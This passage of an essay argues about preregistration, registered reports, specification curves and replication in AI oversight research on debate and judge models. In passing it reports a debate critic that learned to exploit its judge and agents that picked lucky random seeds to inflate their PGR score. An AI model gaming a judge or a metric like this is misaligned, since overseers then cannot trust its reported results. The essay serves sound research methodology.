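The table and the ledger are more believable because both include unfavorable results, though these don't prove any of the dates. Yin reports that two of eight predictions were wrong, and a company has little to gain from inventing evidence against its own product.

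All three teams could have spent a few extra minutes uploading the same documents to a public registry, which would have established when the plans existed. Yin acknowledges that the records are "not a third-party notarization", and Han and Kim acknowledge that their record is not an entry in an external registry.

But registering a plan doesn't prove that it was written before the first run. Han and Kim collected about 130,000 judge responses in a day for $237. With that budget, a dishonest team could run the whole experiment in private, write a plan that fits the results, register it and run the experiment again. Vaccaro's template calls for researchers to disclose their pilots, so a team hiding one would have to lie about it rather than just leave it out. Sealed tasks offer better protection, because the team can't run a pilot on questions it doesn't have.

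### What it costs

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite a survey in which researchers recommended preregistration overall but said it could make projects longer and more stressful. Preregistration doesn't seem to delay publication. In van den Akker and colleagues' comparison, review took an average of 258 days for preregistered studies and 269 for the others. The preregistered papers also received slightly more citations.

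Larger samples may be a bigger expense. If a power analysis shows that a team needs twice as many human judgments as it had planned, the trial costs roughly twice as much. The team has to find the extra money, though this isn't really a cost of registration, since the smaller trial would have been inadequate anyway.

If a team realises halfway through that it registered a poor analysis, it should report both that analysis and the better one. Readers may find this tedious, but it lets them see whether the change affected the verdict.

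### Is the field too young for this?

Most oversight research is exploratory, and a strict plan could discourage researchers from following up on surprises. In the debate training run described earlier, for example, the most important observation may have been that the critic learned to exploit the judge.

A plan restricts only the test it covers. A team can explore for a year, register the final week, and still report surprises from that week if it labels them as exploratory. Registered reports don't seem to be duller than ordinary papers, either. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and found no difference in novelty or creativity. This evidence is limited because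 the researchers who wrote the registered reports had chosen that format.

AI models also change faster than most things researchers study. A provider may withdraw a judge model before a trial ends, or update it without changing its name. This mainly affects trials with human judges, which can last months. Michael and colleagues collected data for half a year, while Han and Kim collected theirs in a day.

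Besides naming an exact model version, the plan can schedule debate and consultancy sessions alternately, so that an update would affect both about equally. It can also specify what happens if the model becomes unavailable. For example, the trial could be declared void if fewer than half of the verdicts are in, and otherwise analysed with the data collected so far. If the team decided this afterwards, it could keep or discard an unfinished trial depending on whether it liked the results.

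### Arbitrary thresholds and bad measures

The 0.05 threshold for Han and Kim's agreement score is somewhat arbitrary. With a threshold of 0.02, the result on dialogues would have been large enough, although it would still not have been significant after the correction. Anyone who objects to the threshold can apply another to the estimate and its interval. Fixing a threshold early, even a somewhat arbitrary one, prevents anyone from choosing it to fit the result.

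A plan doesn't have to rely on a significance test either. Vaccaro points out that researchers can register an estimate with its interval, or a prediction and the rule for scoring it.

A fixed target can also encourage people to aim for the number instead of what it represents. The agents that picked lucky random seeds to raise their PGR did this, though a single run on sealed tasks would have given them much less opportunity. The risk grows if a whole field adopts the same threshold on the same tasks, because researchers will develop methods tailored to it. Using new tasks for each trial and adding a separate failure criterion, such as a cap on false acceptances, makes the threshold harder to game.

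Registration also doesn't fix a bad measure or reveal that it is bad. Squoosh had locked several experiments before it audited the labels it was treating as the truth. It found that 148 of 336 recorded winners came from website tests in which the difference between the two pages wasn't statistically significant. The model agreed more with these doubtful labels than with the reliable ones, probably because its answers and the compilers' labels reflected the same ideas about good web design.

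A good reason to prefer registered reports for expensive trials is that reviewers see the plan while the team can still change it. They can ask where the labels come from or why the failure criterion is so lenient. With an ordinary registration, people outside the team might not read the plan until the results are in.

### Does good theory matter more than timing?

Some critics, including the psychologist Aba Szollosi and colleagues, object that science needs better theories more than it needs predictions recorded in advance. If a theory clearly implies a result, anyone can check the implication, so it makes no difference whether someone wrote it down before or after the experiment. If the theory is too vague to imply a particular result, a registered prediction is little more than a guess, and even a correct one would do little to explain why the protocol worked or when it will work again.

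The prime-counting example illustrates the critics' point. Bob can use simple arithmetic to expose Alice's false total, regardless of when the argument was made. The theory of debate with human judges is much looser and, as noted earlier, could explain a benefit on either hard or easy questions, so readers need to know which result the researchers expected.

Committing in advance matters most where theory is weak, as it is in most oversight research. But critics of the practice are right that setting criteria early can't make a theory more precise. A useful plan therefore also states what the theory rules out, such as a large gain from debate when the critic has no advantage over the judge.

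### When other remedies work better

A specification curve is often better than committing in advance when a team has no good reason to prefer one version of its experiment. The team runs every reasonable combination of judge model, prompt and scoring rule, and plots all the results from lowest to highest. Readers can then see whether debate helps in nearly all versions or only a few. This also works on existing data, when it is too late to commit in advance.

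This method has limits because the team still decides which versions are reasonable, and adding several similar prompts that favour debate would shift the whole curve. If every version uses the same 200 questions, luck with those questions affects every result. With human judges, a team can usually vary only the analysis because it can't afford to repeat the debates. Where new versions are easy to run, the team can combine both methods by registering the list of versions in advance, as Vaccaro suggests.

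An independent replication is usually the best test of a published result. If another team gets the same result with new questions, it doesn't matter how many private pilots the first team ran or how it chose its analysis. Claesen and colleagues recount that when psychologists repeated 100 published studies, the number with significant results fell from 97 to 36, and the average effect was half as large. The psychologists could measure how far to trust the original results without knowing what each team had tried and discarded.

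Replication depends on good records, though. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams describe an attempt to repeat 193 experiments from cancer biology. None of the original papers came with a protocol detailed enough to work from, and the project completed only 50 of the experiments. The effects in those 50 were 85% smaller on average than in the original papers. A registered plan with the exact prompts and model versions would make an oversight experiment much easier to repeat.

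A second team can also inherit the first team's mistakes. If both use an answer key with many wrong answers, they may agree and both be misled. And the second team has to commit to its analysis before it starts, since otherwise it could choose whether to confirm or refute the first result.
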